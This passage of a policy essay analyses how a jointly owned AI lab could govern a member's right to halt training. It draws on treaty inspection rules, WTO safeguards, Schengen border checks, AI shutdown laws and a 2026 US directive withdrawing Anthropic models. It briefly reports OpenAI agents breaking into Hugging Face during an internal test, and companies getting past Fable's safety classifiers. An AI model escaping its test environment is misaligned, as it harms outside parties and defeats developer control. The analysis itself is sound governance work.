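- Government A has safety fears worth 11 and expects an industrial gain worth 20. The gain is the predominant reason, but A would have halted the run without it.
- Government B has safety fears worth 9 and expects a gain worth 2. Safety predominates, but without the gain B would have let the run continue.
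- Government C has safety fears worth 3 and expects a gain worth 15. Safety is neither the predominant reason nor enough by itself.

Punishing A would discourage a halt that its fears alone were enough to cause, and punishing B would discourage a government that was mostly sincere. A lab worried about deterring genuine halts should therefore punish only members in C's position, which fail both tests. But real motives aren't given as numbers, and an inquiry that can barely establish whether a government was afraid is unlikely to distinguish a 9 from an 11.

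### Judging the decision instead

A lab could avoid most of these difficulties by asking only whether the halt was reasonable given the evidence available at the time, much as judges applying the 1983 version of Rule 11 asked what a lawyer should have known. The lab would already have most of the evidence it needed, such as test results, monitoring data and the member's own report. It could also decide without accusing a government of lying, which would make it easier for the partners to keep working together.

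The drawback is that sincere members do not always act reasonably and insincere ones often can.

| Halt | If the lab judges motive | If the lab judges reasonableness |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, with good evidence | Cleared, unless the inquiry misjudges the motive | Cleared |
| Genuine, with poor evidence | Cleared, unless the inquiry misjudges the motive | Punished |
| Pretextual, with good evidence | Punished, if anyone can prove the motive | Cleared |
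| Pretextual, with poor evidence | Punished, if anyone can prove the motive | Punished |

A small state with two evaluators might misread an evaluation result, panic, and stop a safe run for a week. A reasonableness test would punish this honest mistake, and other small states might then hesitate to act on early warnings. Members with large technical staffs would have less to fear, because they could make a respectable case for almost any decision.

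In the census case, judges who looked only at reasonableness would have made the opposite error and let the citizenship question through. The Supreme Court found the stated reason for the question reasonable and reasonably explained (Gibson Dunn, 2019), and rejected it only because it was contrived.

A reasonableness test catches fewer pretexts when members prepare well. Suppose 85 per cent of genuine halts and 40 per cent of pretextual ones have evidence that meets the standard. The lab then punishes 60 per cent of pretextual halts and 15 per cent of genuine ones, so a pretextual halt is four times as likely to bring a penalty. But members with a pretext can learn to wait for a worrying test result before halting. Once 80 per cent of their halts meet the standard, the lab punishes only 20 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent of genuine halts. The reasonableness test then distinguishes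 the two kinds of halt about as badly as a finding of "no danger" does.

The standard itself is hard to set. A threshold of a 1 per cent chance of danger, as in the earlier example, would spare nearly all honest members, but probably also most members who halt on a pretext. A stricter standard would catch more pretexts but also punish members for halts that the lab should want.

Even a lenient test would prevent some abuse, because a member would need some evidence of danger before it could stop a run. That might protect the lab from a halt timed to fall just before a breakthrough, if the run was going smoothly. But if there was a warning sign, a government that wanted the delay could cite it as easily as one that feared the run was dangerous.

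## How have treaties dealt with abusive requests and emergency measures?

Treaty negotiators have often had to give governments rights that they might abuse. The treaties banning chemical weapons and nuclear tests let a state request an inspection of another state's territory, but both require the request to be screened first. World Trade Organization rules let a state limit imports and defend the decision later, and the rules of the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, let a state do the same with passport checks at its borders. None of these rights lets one state stop a project that several states own together, so they are only indirect evidence about a joint lab.

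| Right | Check beforehand | Penalty afterwards | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council block it within 12 hours | Possibly some of the inspection's cost | None by July 2025 |
| Nuclear test ban inspection | Needs 30 of 51 Council votes within 96 hours | Costs, and temporary loss of the right to request inspections or sit on the Council | None, because the treaty is not in force |
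| WTO safeguard (emergency import limit) | The importing state's own investigation | Nothing for past harm | Frequent |
| Schengen internal border control | Notice to other states and the European Commission | None from the Commission by mid-2025 | More than 400 notices by the end of 2024 |

### An inspection that goes ahead unless members block it

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site another member controls. The request goes to the 41-member Executive Council and to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. Preparations begin once the request is complete, and the Council's discussions may not delay them. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote within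 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the remaining 39 members must vote against the inspection to block it, so an absence or abstention in effect supports it. The international lawyer Asada (2006) concludes in *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically.

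The accused state gets most of its protection later, at the site. It can keep inspectors waiting for up to about five days after it learns where they want to go. It can also cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of buildings, though it must then make every reasonable effort to show that it is hiding nothing illegal. The treaty allows nearly every request and is meant to limit the harm from abusive ones. Afterwards the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost.

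A nine-member lab could copy the blocking rule, so that seven of the other eight members would have to vote within 12 hours to stop a halt. If each of the eight had a 60 per cent chance of opposing a pretextual halt and a 40 per cent chance of opposing a needed one, as in the earlier voting example, the rule would block just under 1 per cent of needed halts but only about 11 per cent of pretextual ones. In the base case, the break-even ratio would be about 112, compared with 31 when five votes are enough to block. If training continued during the 12 hours, and the harm could occur on any of the next 100 days, the ratio would fall to about 71.

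Neutral voters would also be harder to find in a joint lab. Most members of the OPCW's Council have no direct stake in a dispute between two other states, but every member of the lab loses training time when one of them calls a halt, so excluding the interested parties would leave nobody to vote.

### An inspection that needs approval

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) has the opposite default, under which an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote for it. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against. A state that suspects a secret nuclear explosion must support its request for an inspection with data from the treaty's worldwide network of sensors, its own technical intelligence, or both. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. If the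 Council approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

The two rules can lead to very different outcomes when opinion is divided. If each Council member were equally likely to favour or oppose an inspection, and all voted independently, it would have about a 13 per cent chance of going ahead under the test ban treaty and a 99.9 per cent chance under the chemical weapons treaty.

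The test ban treaty requires Council approval to start an inspection, but not to continue it. Inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all Council members votes to end it. Some steps, such as drilling for radioactive samples or staying longer than 60 days, still need a majority in favour.

The penalties are also more specific than those in the chemical weapons treaty. If the Council rejects or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accuser for the preparations. It can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections, or its right to sit on the Council, for a period the Council chooses. According to FAS's *Article IV*, an analysis that gives the American reading of the treaty, the Council can impose these penalties without asking the full membership.

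These measures apply only if the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, not if it merely falls short of 30 votes. This protects a state whose request was sincere but unpersuasive. A joint lab could make the same distinction by treating a refused halt as a disagreement unless members voted separately that the request was abusive. However, the treaty does not define "abusive", so the Council would face all the difficulties of proving bad faith.

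Nobody has used the procedure, because the treaty has not come into force. It can't do so until 44 named states ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. We therefore can't infer from the lack of requests whether the approval rule or the penalties would discourage them.

### Why the two treaties chose opposite defaults

The test ban treaty has a stricter check on inspection requests than the chemical weapons treaty, even though its inspections are more urgent. Some traces of a nuclear explosion fade quickly, and FAS notes that a slow decision could prevent inspectors from detecting them. Chemical weapons production is harder to hide. Asada cites experts who thought a wait of around five days was acceptable because modern equipment could find traces even after extensive cleaning.

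According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the United States wanted a "red light" rule during the negotiations, under which an inspection would go ahead unless a majority of the Council objected. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel, among others, worried more about political harassment and spying on their military sites, so they wanted a "green light" rule, under which an inspection would need the votes of two-thirds or three-quarters of the Council.

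Much of their concern was about evidence. Only a few states had advanced satellites and other means of watching for nuclear tests, and China argued that letting those states base requests on their own intelligence would put most others at a disadvantage. The US insisted on allowing such intelligence, partly because its military and intelligence agencies might otherwise have refused to tell the Senate that the treaty was verifiable. China eventually accepted this and concentrated on making requests harder to approve.

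By June 1996 the chair of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, had proposed a simple majority, which would have been 26 votes. China refused to sign on those terms, and the dispute threatened the treaty. After further talks in August, and under pressure from the other nuclear powers, the US accepted 30 votes, four more than Ramaker had proposed.

France and Australia had suggested a compromise that a joint lab might find more useful. An inspection based on the shared sensor network would go ahead unless two-thirds of the Council objected, while one based only on a state's own intelligence would need two-thirds in favour. A lab could likewise honour a halt based on its own test results unless members blocked it, and require approval for one based entirely on secret information. This would make it harder to justify a halt with an invented danger. But it would be hardest on a government whose spies had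 learned of a danger that shared test results might miss, such as sabotage inside the lab.

The chemical weapons treaty had no comparable sensor network. Its routine inspections relied on what states declared, and Asada explains that challenge inspections were meant to reach undeclared sites as well. If the Council had been required to approve challenge inspections, it would often have had little shared evidence to base its decision on. That may help explain why the treaty's check on requests was lighter, though states also accepted that inspections would be easy to request in return for control over what inspectors could see.

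For a joint lab, the lesson is mainly political. The state that expects to receive warnings wants a strict screener, and the state that expects to give them wants a lenient one. Founders would probably choose between strict and lenient screening based on where the data centres were and who had the best evaluators, even if the harm from a missed danger justified the opposite choice.

### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

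The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records that no state had requested a challenge inspection in the 28 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. Mathews, who advised the Australian delegation, writes in *The First Review Conference of the CWC* that some people had expected at least three or four a year at first.

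At a review conference in 2003, the US said it believed that Iran had stockpiled chemical weapons, and it named Sudan as another concern, yet it requested no inspection of either country. The screening rule is a poor explanation for this, because the Council would almost certainly have let a request through. Fear of a formal penalty is also a poor explanation, since the only penalty the treaty specifically mentions is paying a share of the costs, which the US could easily have afforded.

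Asada thinks the US had other reasons, such as the fear that inspectors might find nothing at a guilty state's site and the public would take this as proof of innocence. This fits the American position in the negotiations, where the US strongly opposed letting the treaty's governing bodies rule on whether a violation had occurred. But the same fear would be a reason to avoid many other kinds of investigation.

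Fear of retaliation may also explain why the US never requested an inspection. When the US accused Iran in 2003, Iran replied with accusations of its own. An Iranian request to inspect an American site would have been awkward, because a 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, while the treaty gives no right to refuse. Fear of retaliation explains less well why the many smaller states with few secrets to protect never made a request either.

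Asada also suggests that a request could reveal intelligence sources, because the accuser has to provide the information behind its suspicion. A recent case suggests that not every request carries this risk. According to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the OPCW's head said in November 2026 that some states had asked for an explanation of Sudan's conduct under Article IX. The Washington Post had already published claims, based on documents and videos, that Sudan had built a secret chlorine stockpile and tested chlorine bombs. States could have cited the newspaper without exposing a source.

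The same article of the treaty also gives states the milder option of asking the Council to obtain clarification from another member, which then has ten days to reply. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France took part in a joint request of this kind in March 2026. The OPCW has also sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. Some of these countries were victims of poisonings and welcomed the help, so nobody needed to force an inspection on them.

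Governments have also acted outside the treaty. In April 2018 a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. A joint lab's members might likewise bypass an official route they found slow or humiliating.

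The most plausible explanation is that governments had milder alternatives and that a challenge inspection amounted to a public accusation. Fear of retaliation is hard to separate from ordinary diplomatic caution, since both would lead a government to ask for clarification first. The threat of an inspection may also have deterred some violations, though it did not stop Syria, which used chemical weapons after joining the treaty in 2013.

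No government has used this right to request an inspection, even though it is easy to use, so the absence of abuse is only weak evidence that a right to halt AI training unilaterally would not be abused. Whatever discouraged honest requests would have discouraged dishonest ones too. A government that abused an inspection might embarrass a rival and see inside a factory, but it would gain much less than it could from a pretextual halt.

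### Making a halt feel less like an accusation

A member that stops a training run accuses the project of being dangerous, which is less hostile than accusing a neighbour of making poison gas. But the accusation would still single out a state if that state ran the data centre or supplied most of the staff. Members might then not use their right to stop a run until a warning was impossible to ignore.

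Britain wanted challenge inspections to become fairly routine because it thought regular use would make them a better deterrent. India worried about abuse and objected that an inspection, like entering another's house, should not be a casual activity. Asada suggests that a state could begin by requesting an inspection of a friendly country over a technical question.

Under a 1986 European agreement on military transparency, a state that wanted to inspect another's military activities had to have doubts about compliance and give reasons. Inspections became routine, and by 1994 the participants had dropped both requirements. Asada points out that making the same change to the chemical weapons treaty would require a formal amendment, whereas the European agreement was political and easier to change.

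A joint lab could make halts routine from the start by having every member order a brief practice halt each year. With ten members and one-hour halts, the lab would lose about ten hours a year. Members would then find the first hour of a real halt unremarkable, though a three-month halt would still be just as controversial.

It would also keep the equipment working. The OPCW trains inspectors for challenge inspections, but in 2025 it reported that 51 member states had not named the points where inspectors could enter, and 107 had supplied no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use. A right to halt could similarly become hard to use if passwords expired or nobody remembered who was responsible for stopping the chips.

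### Emergency import limits

WTO members can temporarily restrict imports of a product when a surge seriously injures, or threatens to seriously injure, their own industry. These restrictions, called safeguards, do not require wrongdoing by the exporters. Japan's trade ministry, METI, notes that they must apply to a product whatever country it comes from, so a government cannot openly aim one at a single rival.

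A government must investigate at home before taking an emergency measure, but it does not need the WTO's approval. In March 2002 the US announced tariffs on many kinds of steel. The European Communities began a WTO complaint on 7 March, according to antidumping.vn's *Dispute DS248*, but the tariffs still took effect on 20 March. The WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, ruled against them in November 2003.

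The US lost four safeguard cases before the WTO Appellate Body between 2000 and 2003, and each measure had been in force for at least 19 months when it ruled.

| US safeguard | Start | Appellate Body ruling | End | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat gluten | June 1998 | December 2000 | June 2001 | 36 months |
| Lamb | July 1999 | May 2001 | November 2001 | 28 months |
| Steel pipe | March 2000 | February 2002 | March 2003 | 36 months |
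| Steel | March 2002 | November 2003 | December 2003 | 20 months |

The US kept its wheat gluten and steel pipe safeguards for the full three years it had planned. Losing at the WTO did it very little harm, because WTO remedies apply only to the future. A losing state must remove or correct the measure within a reasonable time, and the winner can retaliate if it does not, but nobody repays exporters for sales they have already lost.

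The steel tariffs ended early because the European Union was ready to impose retaliatory tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American exports. President Bush lifted them less than a month after the ruling. A credible penalty can therefore change a government's behaviour quickly, but by then the tariffs had protected American steelmakers for 20 months.

A delay like that would make later sanctions useless against most pretextual halts. If a rival needs about a year to catch up with the leading project, a member could stop training for that long and lift the halt before a tribunal ruled. A joint lab would need to decide cases within days or weeks and penalise members for harm already done, since an order to restart the chips would not recover the lost time.

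The WTO's rulings also do little to separate abusive safeguards from honest ones. *United States definitive safeguard measures on imports of certain steel products*, a legal and economic study of the steel case, calls the requirements for safeguards largely incoherent and says that a state faces "near certainty of defeat" if another challenges it. Lissel, in *Safeguard Measures*, likewise wrote that no safeguard had yet been found to comply with WTO rules. Panels found at least one breach in every ordinary safeguard they reviewed up to 2020. (The US did win a 2011 case over Chinese tyres, but under a special rule for China.)

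In 2021 a WTO panel finally rejected every Chinese claim against US safeguard tariffs on solar panels. The following year, two other panels again found breaches, in US tariffs on washing machines and EU limits on steel.

This record does not show that governments nearly always acted in bad faith. In the steel case, the Appellate Body mainly judged the quality of the US's reasoning, as a lab would under the reasonableness test, and found that the US had not adequately explained how surging imports met the legal conditions. A tribunal that rules against almost everyone will rule against honest and dishonest governments at nearly the same rate, so a large penalty would deter both. Safeguards survived as a practical option partly because the penalty for losing was small.

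The WTO can also lose its power to settle a case. The US blocked the appointment of new Appellate Body judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear new appeals. A state that lost before a panel could then keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that no one could hear. China did so after losing the solar case. A joint lab's members could likewise disable its tribunal by blocking appointments if every appointment required unanimous agreement.

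One WTO rule limits repeated use of safeguards without requiring proof of motive. After a safeguard ends, the state must generally wait as long as it lasted, and at least two years, before imposing another on the same product. A similar rule would stop a member from calling one halt after another. But a training run can become dangerous the week after a false alarm, so the lab would have to let the member ask its partners for a halt during the waiting period. Waiting is much less dangerous in trade, where a second surge of imports might close factories but would not cause an irreversible catastrophe.

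### Border checks that never quite end

Schengen states normally let people cross the borders between them without passport checks. A state can bring checks back if it faces a serious threat to public policy or internal security. It tells the other members and the European Commission, usually four weeks in advance, but can start at once in an emergency. Neither the Commission nor the other members can veto the decision.

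Governments gave 36 such notices between 2006 and the summer of 2015. By the end of 2024 the total had passed 400, counting each renewal separately. Migration, terrorist attacks and the pandemic account for much of the increase, so the numbers alone are not evidence of abuse. The length of some controls is more troubling. Germany and Austria brought back checks in September 2015, France followed in November, and all three still had some in 2025. For most of that time, the rules allowed a state acting alone to keep controls for at most six months in response to one foreseeable threat.

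The Court of Justice of the European Union considered Austria's repeated renewals of border controls in case C-368/20. Austria had renewed the controls several times on its own authority when, in 2019, a traveller arriving from Slovenia refused to show his passport and was fined €36. In April 2022 the court ruled that a state could not exceed the six-month limit unless it faced a threat distinct from the original one. It also ruled that a state could not punish someone for refusing to show a passport at an unlawful check. Austria did not appear to have shown a new threat since November 2017, though the court left the final decision to the Austrian judge.

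The ruling came more than four years after that date, and Austria continued its checks. The requirement for a new threat was also easier to meet than it sounds. In July 2022 France's highest administrative court upheld French controls after accepting that the government had identified new or renewed threats. A member of a joint lab could similarly extend a halt by citing a fresh test result each time the previous justification expired.

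In 2024 the EU reformed its rules on internal border controls. A state can now keep controls for up to two years in response to a foreseeable threat, and for a third year in exceptional circumstances. It must assess the risk when it extends controls beyond six months, and the Commission must give an opinion once they have lasted a year, but the state does not have to follow that opinion. The reform brought the law closer to what governments were already doing. A limit can fail this way when the states that break it also help write the rules.

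By mid-2025 the Commission had not taken any state to court for keeping internal border controls too long. Most of the pressure came from individual travellers who went to court. In March 2025, Bavaria's highest administrative court ruled that a 2022 check on a train from Austria had been unlawful. The Commission may have been reluctant to confront several large states at once, especially as many voters supported the checks. A joint lab's members might be just as reluctant to punish a partner, and there would be no equivalent of the travellers to bring a case instead.

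A border check is less disruptive than a training halt because most people and goods still get through, so neighbours can more easily tolerate years of renewals. Partners who owned thousands of idle chips would probably lose patience much sooner. Border guards also work for the government that ordered the checks and continue until it tells them to stop. If the lab controlled its own machines, its engineers could restart the chips when a halt expired, without waiting for the member that had ordered it to agree.

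## Do AI laws and actual AI stoppages put the stop or the review first?

AI laws and actual AI stoppages are more like the joint lab case than import tariffs or border checks are, but most of them concern finished models that are already available. Hardly any laws apply to training runs. In the recent cases where training stopped, the developer itself chose to stop.

In October 2026, Perez published a survey of forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company safety policies. Only seven contain a binding rule on stopping: the EU's AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. A rule counted if it let a public authority order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required developers to build in a halting mechanism.

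Some of the seven are narrow. The California act requires a developer to cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. Other customers can keep using the system. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts provide for stopping a system while it is running.

None of the seven fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. Coordination is hard because an AI agent, which carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, may use one firm's model, another's servers and a third's tools. If the first firm switches off its model, other systems may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. Cutting the power may destroy the logs investigators need.

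A training run is simpler to stop, but a joint lab would badly need rules for resuming one. A member that halts training on a pretext gains much more if nobody has the authority to end the halt than if it expires on a fixed date.

### Who can order a stop, and on what grounds

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the situation of a joint lab's members, because one state can act before the others agree. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a risky AI system in breach of the act gives the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't, the authority must restrict or withdraw the system. The EU reviews the measure afterwards under Article 81, and if the Commission finds it justified, every member state must restrict the system too.

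Until then, the measure applies only in the state that took it. A government that acted on a pretext would mainly deprive its own residents of the product, but a member that halted a shared training run would stop it for everyone at once.

Article 93 separately lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot. Perez treats such a request as binding, because a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover what companies sell. The act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority can order anyone to use it.

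Korea puts the stop first on paper. The head of any central government agency can tell a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to, so it is the first to judge whether the stop is justified. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government would work in a real emergency. Under Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the authorities can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. China's 2023 rules for generative AI reserve suspension for providers that refuse to correct a problem and for serious cases.

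The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would more firmly put the stop first. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system once a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown order, and loss of control over the system. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day.

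The same official would issue the order and hear the first appeal, so a company that suspected the order was a pretext would have to wait for the court to get an independent review. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, no conditions for restarting and no penalty for an order made in bad faith.

It would also miss most dangers that arise in training. It covers companies that make an AI system available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and it counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test. A lawyer could argue that the testing exemption covered the break-in, or that it ended when the agents left the controlled environment.

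Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that puts the review first. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington, D.C. would then decide whether to halt the model.

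| Rule | Who can order a stop | On what showing | When review comes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 79–81 | A national authority | The system breaks the act and poses a risk | National evaluation and time to comply first, EU review afterwards | Enacted in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary | In the EU courts afterwards | Enacted in 2024 |
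| Korean informatization act, Article 60 | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The recipient can refuse for good cause | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | After the stop | In a House subcommittee in October 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Before the stop | A draft under revision in October 2026 |

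According to Perez, the AI Act's related powers in Articles 82 and 83 apply from 2 August 2026. The Kill Switch bill had one co-sponsor and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

None of these rules targets training. A California bill, S.B. 1047, came closer. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run as well as the finished model, and to state in advance when they would do so. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

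### The June 2026 directive

The US government used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force a company to withdraw its most advanced models. The case concerned the use of released models, but it is the closest real example of a government stopping an AI project for reasons the project's owner disputed.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests). The government had helped test these safeguards. Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, cite a person close to the company who said the government had also approved the release.

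Two days later, Amazon's chief executive told the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards. The administration had asked Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, for its views, according to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions. A White House official said the National Security Agency had seen Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof" (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, Politico).

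On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports the company's account of a 1 p.m. call in which the government cited a national security threat, gave no details and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, even an Anthropic employee, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

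### The government's case and the company's

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had acted reluctantly. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports his account that officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the bypass, and that Amodei called it a minor risk and refused to fix it. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business) reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

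Officials also worried about who was using Mythos. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House said it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been given access to Mythos. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that another official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. An official who believed all this could hardly have left a powerful hacking tool online while experts debated it.

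Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company thought that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything, and a spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the bypass and the controls. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

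Lutnick's letter did name the risk of foreign military use, so the fairer version of Perez's point about the undisclosed security finding is that officials gave a reason but did not publish the evidence for it.

The review took place while the models were offline. Anthropic staff met officials almost every day, and the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, about two and a half weeks after the shutdown.

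Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that when the company repeated Amazon's work, several weaker models identified the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If those tests are right, officials were correct that someone had got past the safeguards but overestimated what an attacker would gain. An ordinary technical review could have established this in a few days, whether or not the models were offline.

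Nobody outside the Commerce Department had to approve the order formally. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, testified in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that a letter of this kind did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The government could therefore impose the restriction with less internal checking than it would need to grant an exception to it.

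Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal basis plausible but was unsure how far it reached, because using a model over the internet may not count as exporting it. He also gave reasons to suspect that the stated justification was a pretext. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, the defence secretary celebrated the order, and officials reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models. Sacks denied any connection to that dispute, and the public evidence does not settle the question.

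R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticises the government for acting without notice or published criteria, and warns that seemingly arbitrary rules invite gaming and selective compliance. Kessler saw an advantage in the precedent, telling Congress that companies now knew the government had tools to limit their models if they did not follow its voluntary pre-release testing process. OpenAI had already delayed GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, under protest. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system, and noted in October that the administration had still not published its framework.

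When the controls ended, Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to important new models and a significant allocation of computing power. The company presented this as part of a longer collaboration, and there is no public evidence that officials demanded it in return for lifting the order. But if a member of a joint lab halted training and received earlier access to a model while the halt was in force, its partners would suspect it of demanding that access in return for lifting the halt. They would have trouble telling whether the halt was a safety measure or a way to extract concessions.

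### Should a judge have to agree first?

The June episode is a good argument for going to court first. A judge could have asked for Amazon's report and heard both sides on whether weaker models could do the same things. The judge might then have refused the order, or limited it to the behaviour in dispute. A published standard would also have made it harder to single out one company. In an essay that month, Amodei had asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but accepted that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky.

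Critics of Anthropic's draft think it goes too far the other way. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. In June, for example, a letter was enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company had agreed to revise the draft, but the promised change was to its wording on state laws, not to the court's role.

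The draft's threshold is also higher than the one Anthropic proposed in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". A model could meet that threshold months before the risk became imminent.

The earlier base case, in which one halt in ten is needed, helps separate the effect of waiting for a judge from the effect of a strict standard. Suppose the judge is as accurate as the screener in that case but takes three days to decide, and the harm is equally likely to begin on any of the next 100 days. Of 100 needed halts, three come too late and the judge wrongly refuses about ten. The break-even ratio falls from 72 to about 57, so court approval is worth having if missing a danger is less than about 57 times as bad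 as a false halt.

If the judge also has to refuse half of the needed halts because the danger is real but not yet imminent, the ratio drops to about 14. Even if the strict standard caught every pretext, the ratio would rise only to about 17. On these figures, the wait lowers the ratio much less than the standard of proof does. A lab that wanted a court's independence could keep most of the benefit by letting the judge approve a halt on weaker evidence.

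The judge would still depend on other people's technical knowledge. Under Anthropic's draft, much of that knowledge would come from evaluators whom the labs may pay, as long as the payment does not depend on the results. Judges can stop AI systems, but there is little evidence on how they would handle a warning. Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that someone had stopped the system in 241 of them. Courts were responsible for 41 of those stops. The incidents come from a database that mostly records things that had already gone wrong, and a quiet, successful stop is less likely to appear there.

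Court approval makes more sense for a released model than for a training run. Anthropic said that Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people, and suddenly withdrawing a model can disrupt whatever people use it for. A wrongful training halt delays the lab and leaves its chips idle, but it does not take a working product away from anyone. Requiring imminent harm also suits training poorly, because the reason to halt a run is often that the model might become dangerous weeks later.

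A model in training usually threatens fewer people than a released one, which leaves more time to consult a judge. But the Hugging Face attack shows that an unreleased model can also do damage outside the lab.

### When developers stop themselves

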